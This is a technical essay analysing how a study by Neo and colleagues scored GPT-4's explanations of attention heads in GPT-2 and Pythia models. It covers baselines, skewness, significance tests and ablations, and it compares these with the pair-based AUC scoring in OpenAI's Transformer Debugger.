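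Another option is to fix the base rate in advance. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, tests each explanation on four active and four inactive texts and takes the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates, which is zero if either rate is zero. A scorer that always answers "active" scores zero, while one that tosses a coin for each text averages about 0.43, so the chance level depends on how the scorer guesses. A vague explanation that leads the scorer to answer "active" every time therefore scores lower than coin tossing with no explanation.

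## How the scores are spread in five models

On average, GPT-4's explanations scored above the 0.5 expected from random answers in all five subject models, but not far above it. Neo and colleagues report the following:

| Subject model | Parameters | Mean score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 0.650 | −0.132 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 0.610 | +0.113 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.575 | −0.132 |
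| Pythia 160M | 160 million | 0.621 | −0.038 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.574 | −0.098 |

Very different distributions of scores can have a mean of 0.575. If 15% of the explanations for GPT-2 Large were perfect and the rest were worthless, the mean would be 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575. The mean could also be 0.575 if every explanation were slightly informative and none were good. Only in the first case could a researcher find good explanations to use.

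Neo and colleagues drew a histogram for each model, with scores from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis and the number of heads on the vertical axis. The vertical axis goes up to 60 for the two smallest models, 160 for GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 1.4B, and 175 for GPT-2 Large. The researchers write that several heads have high scores, but they don't give a number or a cut-off.

### Heads or pairs

The histograms almost certainly count pairs of a neuron and a head, although the vertical axis is labeled "Number of Heads". GPT-4 explains heads separately for each neuron, so a head that helps activate five neurons can get five scores. The examples in the paper also list a layer, a neuron and a head together. The scale of one histogram, from a run on randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Large, also suggests pairs. Its vertical axis goes up to 500, so if each head counted once, a single bar would hold about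 two-thirds of the model's 720 heads. The code would confirm this, but the paper includes only pseudocode and no link to the code.

Counting pairs gives more weight to heads paired with many neurons. It also makes the scores less independent than they look, because all the heads paired with one neuron are tested on the same ten prompts. An unusual set of prompts can raise or lower many scores at once.

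Neo and colleagues report neither the number of pairs nor the standard deviation of the scores, so the uncertainty in the means can only be guessed. Suppose a small model has 300 pairs and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of its mean would be 0.2/√300, or about 0.012, and that of the difference between two such models would be about 0.016. The shared prompts would make both figures larger. On these assumptions, the gap of 0.075 between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large is probably real, while the gap of 0.029 between GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M could easily be noise.

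### What skewness measures

Skewness describes how lopsided a distribution is. For $n$ scores $E_i$ with mean $\bar E$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{E_i-\bar E}{s}\right)^3 .$$

Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and makes the largest deviations count most, so a few very low scores make the skewness negative and a few very high ones make it positive. Statisticians call a distribution with negative skewness "left-skewed" because its longer tail is on the left, but Neo and colleagues call it a "rightwards-skew" because most of the scores lie to the right of the mean.

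The formula subtracts the mean, so skewness can't show whether the mean is above chance. Adding 0.1 to every score would raise the mean by 0.1 and leave the skewness exactly as it was. Two invented sets of five scores make the point more sharply:

| Scores | Mean | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44 | −1.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.56 | +1.5 |

The first set has the "rightwards" skew but does worse than guessing on average. The second has the opposite skew and does better. The real data contain a milder example: GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large have the same skewness to three decimal places, with means of 0.650 and 0.575. (The match may be a coincidence or a copying slip.)

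In their February 2024 version, Neo and colleagues gave only the skewness for each model and concluded from the rightward skews that the explanations beat chance. In the conference version, they add the means and significance tests and concede that skew alone is not enough. But they still describe the distributions for the other four models as skewed rightwards, which is wrong for GPT-2 Medium, whose skewness is +0.113. They interpret positive skewness in the random-neuron run as a sign of less useful explanations. By that reasoning, GPT-2 Medium should have worse explanations than GPT-2 Large, but its mean score is higher.

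The signs of the five skewness values may not mean much, since none of the values is clearly different from zero given its standard error. For $n$ independent scores from a normal distribution, that error is roughly √(6/n), which is 0.14 for 300 pairs and 0.08 for 1,000.

Skewness can help distinguish the two ways of reaching a mean of 0.575. In a simple case where five of the ten test prompts are active and GPT-4 answers "active" five times, a mixture of 15% perfect explanations and 85% worthless ones would have a skewness of about +0.45, because the perfect scores form a long tail on the right. If every explanation gave GPT-4 the same slight advantage, the skewness would be about −0.08. The reported value for GPT-2 Large, −0.13, is much closer to the second figure. This is only suggestive, because the number of active prompts varies in real tests, but it counts against the idea that a small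 group of excellent explanations produces the whole advantage over guessing. The argument is weaker for GPT-2 Small, because its mean would require 30% perfect explanations, and that mixture would have a skewness of only +0.09.

### Ten, twenty or thirty examples

Neo and colleagues also varied the number of prompts that GPT-4 received when writing an explanation. They did this only for GPT-2 Large:

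| Prompts per neuron | Mean score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.571 | +0.02 |
| 20 | 0.575 | −0.13 |
| 30 | 0.565 | −0.05 |

They chose 20 because it had the highest mean and the strongest rightward skew. But the means differ by at most 0.010, and with 1,000 pairs per run the standard error of a difference would be about 0.009. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that 20 is best, and the choice probably matters little.

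The three runs probably don't cover the same heads either. The 25% to 75% filter allows 3 to 7 active prompts out of 10 but 8 to 22 out of 30, so a head near either limit could pass in one run and fail in another. The longer lists also include prompts that activate the neuron less strongly.

Still, going from 10 to 30 prompts did not raise the mean score, so Neo and colleagues' proposal to show GPT-4 more prompts looks unpromising. If GPT-4 mainly lacked examples, tripling their number should have helped at least a little. Either GPT-4 fails to find the pattern in the examples it has, or many of these heads have no pattern that a short description can capture.

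### Larger models, lower means

The mean score falls with model size in both families, from 0.650 to 0.610 to 0.575 in GPT-2 and from 0.621 to 0.574 in Pythia. Bills and colleagues also found lower scores in larger models for neurons, but scores rise with model size in later work that describes heads as short programs.

Three GPT-2 models and two Pythia models are a small sample. If the differences between models had nothing to do with size, the GPT-2 models would still fall in this order one time in six and the Pythia models one time in two, so both orders would occur together one time in twelve.

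GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M are the closest match in size, but their mean scores differ by 0.029. The means of GPT-2 Large and Pythia 1.4B differ by only 0.001, although Pythia 1.4B is nearly twice as large. These size comparisons leave out the embeddings, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) recommend in *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the Pythia models. Without embeddings, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M each have about 85 million parameters. Pythia 160M has a larger total only because it stores separate embeddings for input and output, while GPT-2 uses one set for both.

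### What else changed with size

Neo and colleagues searched more layers and neurons in larger models. The models also have different numbers of heads, according to the GPT-2 specifications in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) and the Pythia specifications from Biderman and colleagues.

| Subject model | Heads | Layers searched | Neurons | Mean score |
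|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 × 12 = 144 | last 3 of 12 | 60 | 0.650 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 × 12 = 144 | last 3 of 12 | 60 | 0.621 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 × 16 = 384 | last 4 of 24 | 80 | 0.610 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 × 16 = 384 | last 4 of 24 | 80 | 0.574 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 × 20 = 720 | last 5 of 36 | 200 | 0.575 |

The number of neurons selected per layer can't fully explain the fall in mean score, because the mean also fell among the models other than GPT-2 Large, which all used 20. However, 20 neurons are a different share of each model's layers. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) gives 3,072 neurons per layer for the GPT-2 Small design and 4,096 for the Medium design, so the top 20 are 0.65% of one and 0.49% of the other. The top 20 are 0.24% of a layer in Pythia 1.4B, which has 8,192 neurons per layer, and the top 40 are 0.78% in GPT-2 Large. If selecting a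 larger share brought in worse neurons and lowered the scores, Pythia 1.4B should score higher than GPT-2 Large, but their scores are level.

The number of heads is harder to rule out as an explanation. Going from GPT-2 Small to Medium involves exactly the same change in layers, heads and search method as going from Pythia 160M to 1.4B, but the parameter count, excluding embeddings, rises by a factor of 3.6 in GPT-2 and 14 in Pythia. The mean score falls by 0.040 in GPT-2 and 0.047 in Pythia. If the fall depended on parameter count, and Pythia followed the rate seen between GPT-2 Small and Large, its mean should have fallen by about 0.09. The similar falls fit the change in layers and heads better, although each mean is uncertain enough that this could be luck.

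A larger number of heads could also plausibly lower the scores by itself, because the two-standard-deviation threshold for an active head depends on the attributions of all the heads. Suppose only one head excites a neuron and the others contribute nothing. The threshold is then 17% of that head's attribution with 144 heads, 10% with 384 and 8% with 720, because the additional zeros lower both the mean and the standard deviation. Heads with weaker contributions can therefore count as active in a larger model. A weak head may cross the threshold for reasons unrelated to the phrase in the prompt, which would make its activity harder to explain.

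Layer depth is also confounded with model size. Neo and colleagues searched the last quarter of the layers in the smallest models but only the last seventh in GPT-2 Large. A deeper model also has more layers in which a head's output can influence other heads before reaching the neuron, and the attribution score doesn't count these indirect effects. They don't break down the scores by layer, so depth remains a possible cause.

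### Differences between the families

GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia on the Pile, which is also the source of the test prompts. They used about 300 billion of its 334 billion tokens, so most of the prompts were probably in Pythia's training data. GPT-2's training data came from a different collection of web pages. A model that has memorised a passage may predict its next word without relying on the kind of context that GPT-4 looks for.

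Pythia has separate input and output embeddings, and the choice between them affects which neurons are selected, because only the output embedding shows which word a neuron promotes. Neo and colleagues' formula refers only to "the embedding". Their Pythia examples, such as an "about" neuron that is active after "very little is known", suggest that they used the output embedding.

GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in the order of computation. In GPT-2, a layer's attention block runs before its feed-forward block, so its heads can influence neurons in the same layer, whereas in Pythia the two blocks run in parallel and they cannot. The published attribution formula still scores same-layer heads in Pythia, so some of its "active" heads may have no effect on the neuron. This could affect up to 12 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M and 16 of the 384 in Pythia 1.4B.

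Design choices like these can change explanation scores even when size stays the same. Bills and colleagues got better scores for neurons by training subject models with different activation functions, the fixed non-linear functions inside neurons. The 0.029 gap between GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M may have a similar cause, if it isn't noise.

### Possible reasons for the fall

Scores may fall in larger models because the heads themselves are different. Larger models may divide work among more heads, or their heads may respond to contexts that are harder to put into words. GPT-4 would then write worse explanations for these heads, though a better explainer might raise their scores somewhat.

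The gap of 0.075 between the mean scores of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large could also come from the scoring, if always giving the more common answer raises scores more in some models than in others. Suppose GPT-4 did this for 30% of the pairs in GPT-2 Small and none in GPT-2 Large, and scored 0.7 instead of 0.5 each time. That would raise the mean for GPT-2 Small by 0.06 without any better explanations. Only GPT-2 Large had a run with random neurons, so the other models have no baseline that could rule this out.

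Two other Pythia models would make a good test of whether model size or the number of heads lowers the scores. Pythia 1B has 128 heads (16 layers of 8), slightly fewer than Pythia 160M, but more than nine times as many parameters outside the embeddings. Pythia 410M has the same 384 heads as Pythia 1.4B and a quarter of the parameters. If size lowers the scores, Pythia 410M should score clearly higher than Pythia 1.4B, and Pythia 1B should score close to Pythia 1.4B. If having more heads lowers them, Pythia 1B should score about as well as Pythia 160M, and Pythia 410M about as badly as Pythia 1.4B.

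## Random baselines and significance tests in the GPT-2 and Pythia study

Neo and colleagues made one comparison run as a baseline for GPT-2 Large's mean score of 0.575. They replaced the next-token neurons with 20 randomly chosen neurons from each of the model's last five layers. The resulting explanations had a mean score of 0.558 and a skewness of +0.230.

### Random neurons, real explanations

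The random baseline randomized only the choice of neurons. GPT-4 still received real prompts, sorted by whether a head was active, and still wrote an explanation for each head. The baseline therefore tests whether next-token neurons are a better choice than other late-layer neurons. It doesn't measure the score a worthless explanation would get, so it can't show whether the explanations do better than guessing.

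The result is only weak evidence that the choice of neuron matters. Next-token neurons score 0.075 above the 0.5 expected from random answers, and random neurons score 0.058 above it, so more than three-quarters of the advantage remains when the neurons are chosen at random. Overlap between the two groups can't explain this, because a random sample of 100 neurons from these layers would include, on average, fewer than one of the 200 next-token neurons.

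The random-neuron run is consistent with two possibilities. GPT-4 may explain heads almost as well when they drive an ordinary neuron. Or its explanations may be nearly worthless in both runs, with most of the 0.058 coming from the scoring rule, which can reward a scorer for giving the same answer ten times. By the same arithmetic as for GPT-2 Small, it would be enough for the scorer to do this for about 30% of the pairs.

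Next-token neurons could be the better choice even if they didn't raise the scores, because an ordinary neuron may not promote any particular word. In that case, a correct explanation of when a head activates the neuron wouldn't show what the head helps to predict.

The two runs also differ in ways that make 0.017 hard to interpret. The random run used half as many neurons, but the vertical axis of its histogram goes up to 500, compared with 175 for the next-token run. Either the scores bunched together much more or many more heads per neuron passed the 25% to 75% activity filter. The second explanation seems somewhat plausible, because prompts that excite a random neuron need not all lead up to the same word, so more heads may switch between active and inactive. The instructions to GPT-4 add further uncertainty, because they normally name the word that the head helps to predict, and Neo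 and colleagues don't explain what they put there for neurons without a clear word.

The difference of 0.017 may not be reliable. Suppose the next-token run had 1,000 scores and the random run had 3,000, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.007 and the p-value about 0.02. But heads paired with the same neuron share test prompts, so their scores may be correlated. A correlation of just 0.1 between those scores would raise the standard error to 0.010 and the p-value to about 0.10.

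The random run's positive skewness (+0.23) could equally come from a few good explanations as from less useful explanations overall, which is how Neo and colleagues interpret it. For example, with five active prompts and five "active" answers, a mixture of 12% perfect explanations and 88% worthless ones would have the observed mean and a skewness of about +0.50. If every explanation were slightly informative, the skewness would be about −0.06. The reported value lies between these, so the random run may contain more standout explanations than the next-token run, whose skewness was −0.13. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since the number of active prompts varies and a different mix of base rates could also change the skewness.

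### How the claim changed

In the February 2024 version, Neo and colleagues inferred from skewness alone that the explanations beat chance. They reported mean scores only for the comparison of 10, 20 and 30 prompts in GPT-2 Large. They gave a skewness but no mean for the random-neuron run, so readers could not see how close that run was to the main result.

In the version they presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, Neo and colleagues concede that skew isn't enough and add two pieces of evidence. All five models had higher mean scores than "the random baseline", and each model's scores differed significantly from that baseline in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. All six skewness values are the same in both versions, so Neo and colleagues probably reanalysed their existing scores.

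The revision was a real improvement but incomplete. The passage on random neurons still relies on skewness, and the mean of 0.558 appears only beneath the histogram, so a reader of the main text would not learn that random neurons did almost as well.

### Which baseline?

Neo and colleagues never define "the random baseline", but the most likely candidate is the random-neuron run. Its histogram, which they label "GPT-2 Large (Random)", is the only one of the six without a p-value, which would make sense if the other five were compared with it. Its mean is also lower than those of all five models.

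If the baseline scores come from real explanations of GPT-2 Large, the test has little to do with random chance. For GPT-2 Large, it compares one set of real explanations with another. For the other four models, it compares their scores with GPT-2 Large's, so a significant result could come from the model, the choice of neurons or both. GPT-2 Small could differ from the baseline just because GPT-4 explains heads in small models better.

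Neo and colleagues may instead have run an unreported random-neuron baseline for each model, which would remove the mismatch between models but still not test the explanations against guessing. Or they may have simulated random yes-or-no answers, which would best match the claim about chance but would not account for any tendency of GPT-4 to give the same answer ten times.

It is unclear which baseline each model had in the study by Neo and colleagues, how many scores were on each side of the comparison, and whether the significance test treated every neuron-head pair as independent. The paper's pseudocode ends at "evaluate and report explanation quality", with no step for a baseline or a significance test. The code could settle these questions, but the paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, the conference's online archive, has only a PDF.

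### What a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares cumulative curves. For a set of scores, the curve $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$, so it climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_1(x) - F_2(x)\right| .$$

For example, if the scores are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and the baseline scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, then one of the five scores is at or below 0.4, compared with three of the five baseline scores. The difference between these proportions is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The difference is smaller at every other score, so $D$ is 0.4.

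With $n$ and $m$ independent scores in two large samples, the p-value for a clear gap is approximately

$$p \approx 2\exp\left(-2D^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\right).$$

With 600 scores on each side, a gap of about 0.08 gives a p-value of 0.05. The formula assumes that scores can take any value, but head explanation scores take only certain values. This mismatch makes the p-values somewhat too large, so it isn't a reason to doubt the small ones.

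Solving the formula for $D$ shows how large a gap each reported p-value implies, for two invented sample sizes:

| Subject model | Reported p-value | Gap with 300 scores a side | Gap with 1,000 scores a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.13 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.23 | 0.13 |
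| Pythia 1.4B | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.22 | 0.12 |

A p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the number of scores, so it isn't an effect size. Neo and colleagues report neither $D$ nor the sample sizes, so the smaller p-values for GPT-2 don't establish that its explanations beat the baseline by more than Pythia's do.

Even the gap wouldn't show that the explanations are better, because the test responds to any difference in shape. Two sets of pure guesses can fail it. Suppose every head in one set is active on five of its ten test prompts and the scorer places five "active" answers at random. In the other set, every head is active on three prompts and the scorer places three "active" answers at random. Both sets have an average score of 0.5, but their curves differ:

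| Score | Share at or below it, five active prompts | Share at or below it, three active prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10% | 29% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 82% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The largest gap is 0.32. With 600 scores in each set, the p-value would be about 10⁻²⁶, far smaller than any in the study, even though neither set contains any information about the heads. The effect would be weaker in real runs because they mix many base rates, but the procedure does not ensure that the mix is the same for next-token neurons, random neurons and different models.

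If the random-neuron run was the baseline for the GPT-2 Large result, the result looks like a difference in the shape of the score distributions. The difference between two distributions' means equals the signed area between their cumulative curves. A gap of 0.16 between the curves across the whole range of scores would make the means differ by 0.16, nearly ten times the actual 0.017. So the curves must either be far apart over only a narrow range or cross, with a deficit at some scores canceling most of the advantage at others.

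The p-values are also accurate only if the scores are independent. For example, with 100 scores on each side, a gap of 0.1 between the curves gives a p-value of about 0.70. Copying every score ten times leaves the curves unchanged but lowers the p-value to 0.00009. Scores that share a neuron's test prompts are not exact copies, but they contain less information than the same number of independent scores. If sharing prompts cut the effective number of scores to a quarter of the actual number, the p-value would rise to 0.0006 for GPT-2 Small and to about 0.05 for Pythia 1.4B. Most of the differences would probably remain significant after a correction for this. The larger problem is that we don't know what baseline the scores were compared with.

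### Shuffling the explanations

Researchers could build a better baseline by giving each head an explanation that GPT-4 wrote for another head, scoring it in the usual way, and measuring how much the mean score falls. This would break the match between explanations and heads while keeping the prompts, the heads' activity and GPT-4's response patterns the same.

Shuffling explanations among heads paired with the same neuron would need no further use of GPT-4. These heads share ten test prompts, and the scorer receives only the explanation and a prompt, so its answers for head A's explanation can be compared with head B's activity. Anyone with the saved answers could run the test on a laptop. Repeating the shuffle 10,000 times would give a null distribution for the mean score, and if no shuffled mean reached the real one, the p-value would be about 0.0001.

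Swapping explanations within a neuron can bias the baseline, as the two "number" heads show. Suppose four of the test prompts concern rankings, four concern identification numbers and two concern neither. Head 519 is active for the rankings. With head 548's explanation, GPT-4 answers "active" for the four identification numbers, so its precision is 0 and its negative predictive value is 2/6. The score is 0.17, well below chance, because the borrowed explanation is informative about when head 519 is *inactive*. A baseline this low would exaggerate the benefit of the right explanation. Two heads that respond to the same context would have the opposite effect, since each one's explanation would fit the other.

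Borrowing explanations from other neurons avoids both problems but creates another. For example, a description of phone and passport numbers fits almost no prompt that leads up to "as", so GPT-4 might answer "inactive" every time. That can score well under the published rule, but not under balanced accuracy. I would therefore run both kinds of shuffle with balanced accuracy and trust the result most if they agreed.

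The main result should be the difference between the mean scores of matched and shuffled explanations, with an interval around it. Because scores from the same neuron are related, researchers should resample whole neurons. For GPT-2 Small, they would draw 60 neurons at random from the original 60, with repeats allowed, keep all the heads paired with each one, and recompute the difference. They would repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. A reader would learn much more from a result such as "the right explanation raises the mean score by 0.04, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.07" than from a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴. The interval would still be slightly too narrow if the same heads appeared with many neurons.

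This would show whether explanations help on average. Identifying *which* heads have good explanations requires a correction for the number of heads tested. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 for 1,000 neuron-head pairs. But if a test has ten prompts, five of them active, randomly guessing which five are active gives a perfect score one time in 252, a p-value of 0.004. No pair tested this way could pass, however good its explanation. A perfect score could pass only with at least 18 prompts, half of them active.

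The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it only limits the expected share of false discoveries, for instance to 5%. About four in 1,000 such tests would give a perfect score by chance. The procedure would accept the perfect scores if there were at least 80 of them, since four is 5% of 80. Ten prompts per head could therefore be enough to identify a group of well-explained heads, but only if that group were fairly large. The published histograms don't include the counts needed to check this.

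### Switching heads off

Neo and colleagues also made a check that doesn't depend on the head explanation score. In the three GPT-2 models, they ran the test prompts twice, once normally and once with a head's output set to zero, and recorded how much the probability of the neuron's word fell. If a head helps to predict "as" in some contexts, zeroing its output should lower the probability of "as" more in those contexts than in others.

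In all three GPT-2 models, the plotted changes show a larger fall when the head was active than when it was inactive. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests comparing the changes on active and inactive prompts gave p-values of 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ for GPT-2 Small, 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ for Medium and 2.09 × 10⁻²³ for Large. The baseline is clear this time because the tests compare two groups of prompts for the same heads. The February version already included these tests.

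Sample size could account for most of the fall in p-values from Small to Large. Neo and colleagues studied 60 neurons in Small and 200 in Large. With the same gap between the curves, a sample a little over four times as large would be enough to lower Small's p-value to Large's. The falling p-values therefore don't show that ablation matters more in larger models.

The plotted effects range from a decrease of 0.06 to an increase of 0.06 in probability, with outliers cut off. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that these changes are small relative to the original probabilities. They suggest that other heads may respond to the same context, or that backup heads may take over when one is missing. In either case, an explanation could describe a head's activity correctly without identifying something the model depends on.

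Raw probabilities are also an awkward measure for this comparison. If ablation reduces a word's log-odds by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 falls by 0.025, while a probability of 0.98 falls by only 0.002. Active and inactive prompts could therefore show different changes just because the word was more predictable in one group. Measuring changes in log-odds would remove this problem. Replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero would also help isolate the part of the output that varies with context.

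The ablation check adds evidence that the attribution score picks out heads with some effect on the model's predictions. Unlike that score, ablation also captures any effect a head has through other heads. The result isn't very surprising, since the active heads are by definition the ones that most strongly activate a neuron chosen for promoting the word. But the check could have failed, for example if other parts of the model had cancelled out the neuron's contribution.

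Neo and colleagues present the ablations as a check on whether the explanations are faithful. This stronger claim depends on how they sorted the prompts. Their phrase "labeled as head-active" could refer to GPT-4's predictions, but the plot's caption refers to whether the head was active. If they used the head's real activity, the explanations played no part in the test and could not have affected the p-values.

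To test the wording by ablation, researchers would sort the prompts using only GPT-4's predictions. For head 519 and the "as" neuron, if the explanation "refers to an approximate range" is right, ablating the head should change little on "membership perks, as well as". If "the word *as* occurs twice" is right, ablation should lower the probability of "as". Researchers could ablate the head on a few dozen such prompts and see which prediction held. Repeating the test with shuffled explanations would show how much of the difference came from the wording.

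## Scoring explanations by pairs of tokens

OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, a tool for working out why a small language model gives a particular output, in March 2024, a month after Neo and colleagues posted the first version of their study. Its explainer and scorer for attention heads both work on pairs of tokens. An explanation names the tokens a head attends to and those it attends from, as in "attends to the token 'golf' from golf-related tokens". It is meant to hold for the head in general, whereas Neo and colleagues' explanations concern a head's effect on one neuron.

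### How strong a pair is

A head can attend heavily to a token and copy almost nothing from it. OpenAI's measure of strength therefore multiplies the attention weight by the length of the vector that the attended token supplies:

$$s_{i,j} = a_{i,j}\,\lVert x_j W_V W_O\rVert .$$

In the "Ralph" example, the three pairs that start from "R" have these strengths:

| Token attended to | Attention weight | Length of vector | Strength |
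|---|---|---|---|
| " Ralph" | 0.665 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| " laughed" | 0.245 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| "R" | 0.090 | 1.41 | 0.13 |

A vector's length doesn't depend on its direction, so reversing the vector for " Ralph" would leave all three strengths unchanged. Like the attention weights, this measure can't show whether the head makes "alph" more or less likely.

### Writing the explanation

The explainer model receives a head's strongest pairs, each marked in its surrounding text, and completes a sentence of the form "this attention head attends to … from …". It also receives worked examples based on heads in GPT-2 XL. One is the golf head, which attends strongly from "course", "greens" and "Rory" (the golfer Rory McIlroy) back to "golf". Another head attends from "her" to "his" in "his or her cellphone", and the sample answer is that it attends to male-related tokens from paired female-related ones.

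Unlike GPT-4 in the study by Neo and colleagues, OpenAI's explainer receives only strong pairs from the head it is explaining, which makes it hard to tell how broad a pattern is. For example, "attends to *golf* from golf-related tokens" and "attends to *golf* from any later token" fit the strong pairs equally well, and only weak pairs could distinguish between them.

### Ten probabilities

From a set of text excerpts, the program takes the head's five strongest pairs and five random weak pairs, each with less than a tenth of the maximum strength. It gives the scorer model one pair at a time, marked in its text, together with the explanation and some solved cases. The model must answer 1 if the head is active on the pair and 0 otherwise. The prediction is the probability the model gives to "1", divided by the combined probability of "1" and "0". For example, if "1" has a probability of 0.60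 and "0" has a probability of 0.20, the prediction is 0.75.

Here is how a test of the golf explanation might go. The strong pairs come from OpenAI's worked example, as does the weak pair from "72", which is another golfer's score in the same article as "Rory". The other weak pairs and all the probabilities are invented. (A real test should use a head that isn't among the worked examples.)

| From | To | Strength | Probability of "1" |
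|---|---|---|---|
| course | golf | strong | 0.97 |
| greens | golf | strong | 0.94 |
| green | golf | strong | 0.91 |
| 72 | golf | weak | 0.62 |
| Rory | golf | strong | 0.58 |
| Taylor (in "TaylorMade driver") | Golf | strong | 0.35 |
| wind | shots | weak | 0.05 |
| today | swimming | weak | 0.03 |
| holiday | renowned | weak | 0.02 |
| his | aliens | weak | 0.01 |

The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen strong pair ranks above a randomly chosen weak one. Five strong and five weak pairs give 25 comparisons. The strong pairs with "Course", "greens" and "green" rank above all five weak pairs. Those with "Rory" and "Taylor" rank below the weak pair with "72" but above the other four. The strong pair therefore ranks higher in 23 of the 25 comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.92.

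The AUC depends only on how the scorer ranks the pairs. If the scorer gave every strong pair a probability of 0.90 and every weak pair 0.85, the AUC would be 1, even though the scorer had in effect labeled all ten pairs "active". This makes AUC a reasonable metric for a model whose probabilities are consistently too high, but a perfect AUC doesn't guarantee usable yes-or-no predictions.

### What guessing would earn

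Suppose the scorer's ranking has nothing to do with which pairs are strong, and no two probabilities are equal. The five strong pairs can then occupy any five of the ten places in the ranking, which gives the same 252 equally likely cases as in the ten-prompt test. In just one of them, the strong pairs take the top five places and the AUC is 1. An AUC of 0.96 means one lost comparison, which happens only if the lowest strong pair and the highest weak pair trade places. Two comparisons can be lost in two ways: one strong pair loses to two weak pairs, or two strong pairs lose to the same weak pair, as in the golf example. So an uninformed ranking reaches at least 0.92 in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 cases out of 252. Continuing the count gives the upper end of the null distribution:

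| AUC | Ways out of 252 | Chance of at least this AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.96 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.92 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 0.88 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.84 | 5 | 4.8% |

A guesser's scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so single scores are about as noisy as those from Neo and colleagues' ten-prompt classification test. The probabilities still help, as the golf answers show. If those answers were converted to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5, four of the five "active" answers and four of the five "inactive" answers would be right, for a classification score of 0.8. A guesser reaches that score about 10% of the time in the five-and-five case. Ranking the same ten answers by probability gives a p-value of 0.016.

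AUC also removes the advantage of repeating one answer. A scorer that gives every pair the same probability ties all 25 comparisons and gets exactly 0.5, because each tie counts as half a win. The base rate is also the same for every head, because the number of strong pairs is always five.

Ten pairs are still too few to tell which individual heads in a large model have good explanations. If all 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL had worthless explanations, about 19 would score 0.92 or more by chance, and about five of those would have perfect scores.

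Comparison with the null distribution may also make the explanations look better than they are, because a scorer can often guess the right pairs without an explanation. For example, "her" and "his" look more like a pair that some head would connect than "made" and "just" do. The five strongest pairs can also come from a single excerpt and share the same attended token, in which case one lucky guess raises the scores of all five. If the researcher, who supplies the excerpts, reuses the ones the explainer worked from, the explanation will probably be tested on the same pairs it was based on.

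### Easy and hard negatives

OpenAI's code includes a demonstration that scores the explanation "attends from tokens to the first token in the sequence" for a head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. This is a bad case for the method because many heads attend mostly to the first token, often when no other token is relevant to their function. This behavior also makes it harder to describe heads as short programs.

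A head might attend to the first token from commas and spread its attention evenly from every other token. In a 64-token excerpt with four commas, roughly 2,000 of the 2,080 pairs are weak, if all the vectors have similar lengths. Only about 50 of those weak pairs lead to the first token, so a random draw of five weak pairs will include at least one of them about 12% of the time. In the other 88% of tests, no weak pair leads to the first token, so the scorer can reject them all using the vague explanation "attends to the first token". That explanation then gets an AUC of 1, the same as the correct "attends to the first token from commas". When the draw includes one of the 50, the vague explanation still gets an AUC of 22.5/25, or 0.90, because that weak pair ties with all five strong ones.

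Now suppose that all five weak pairs start from tokens other than commas and lead to the first token. The vague explanation fits all ten pairs and scores 0.5 on average, while the correct one still scores 1. These weak pairs are hard negatives, meaning that they differ from the strong pairs only in the respect the explanation should specify. A full test would also need weak pairs that start from a comma and lead somewhere else, to check the part of the explanation about where the pairs lead. OpenAI's worked examples for the scorer include one hard negative, the pair from "72" to "golf", but the program draws its test pairs at random, so few of them will be hard negatives.

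If the head attended to the first token from *every* token, there would be few or no weak pairs of this kind, and the vague explanation would be right. Multiplying by vector length also helps with some heads. An attention weight of 0.9 on a first token with a vector of length 0.1 gives a strength of 0.09, less than the 0.2 from a weight of 0.1 on a token with a vector of length 2. First-token pairs would then drop out of the top five. The code for Anthropic's *headvis*, a tool that displays heads, more bluntly skips the first position when it looks for a head's maximum attention. That would suit a head that does something besides attend to the first token, but it leaves little to explain for a head that doesn't.

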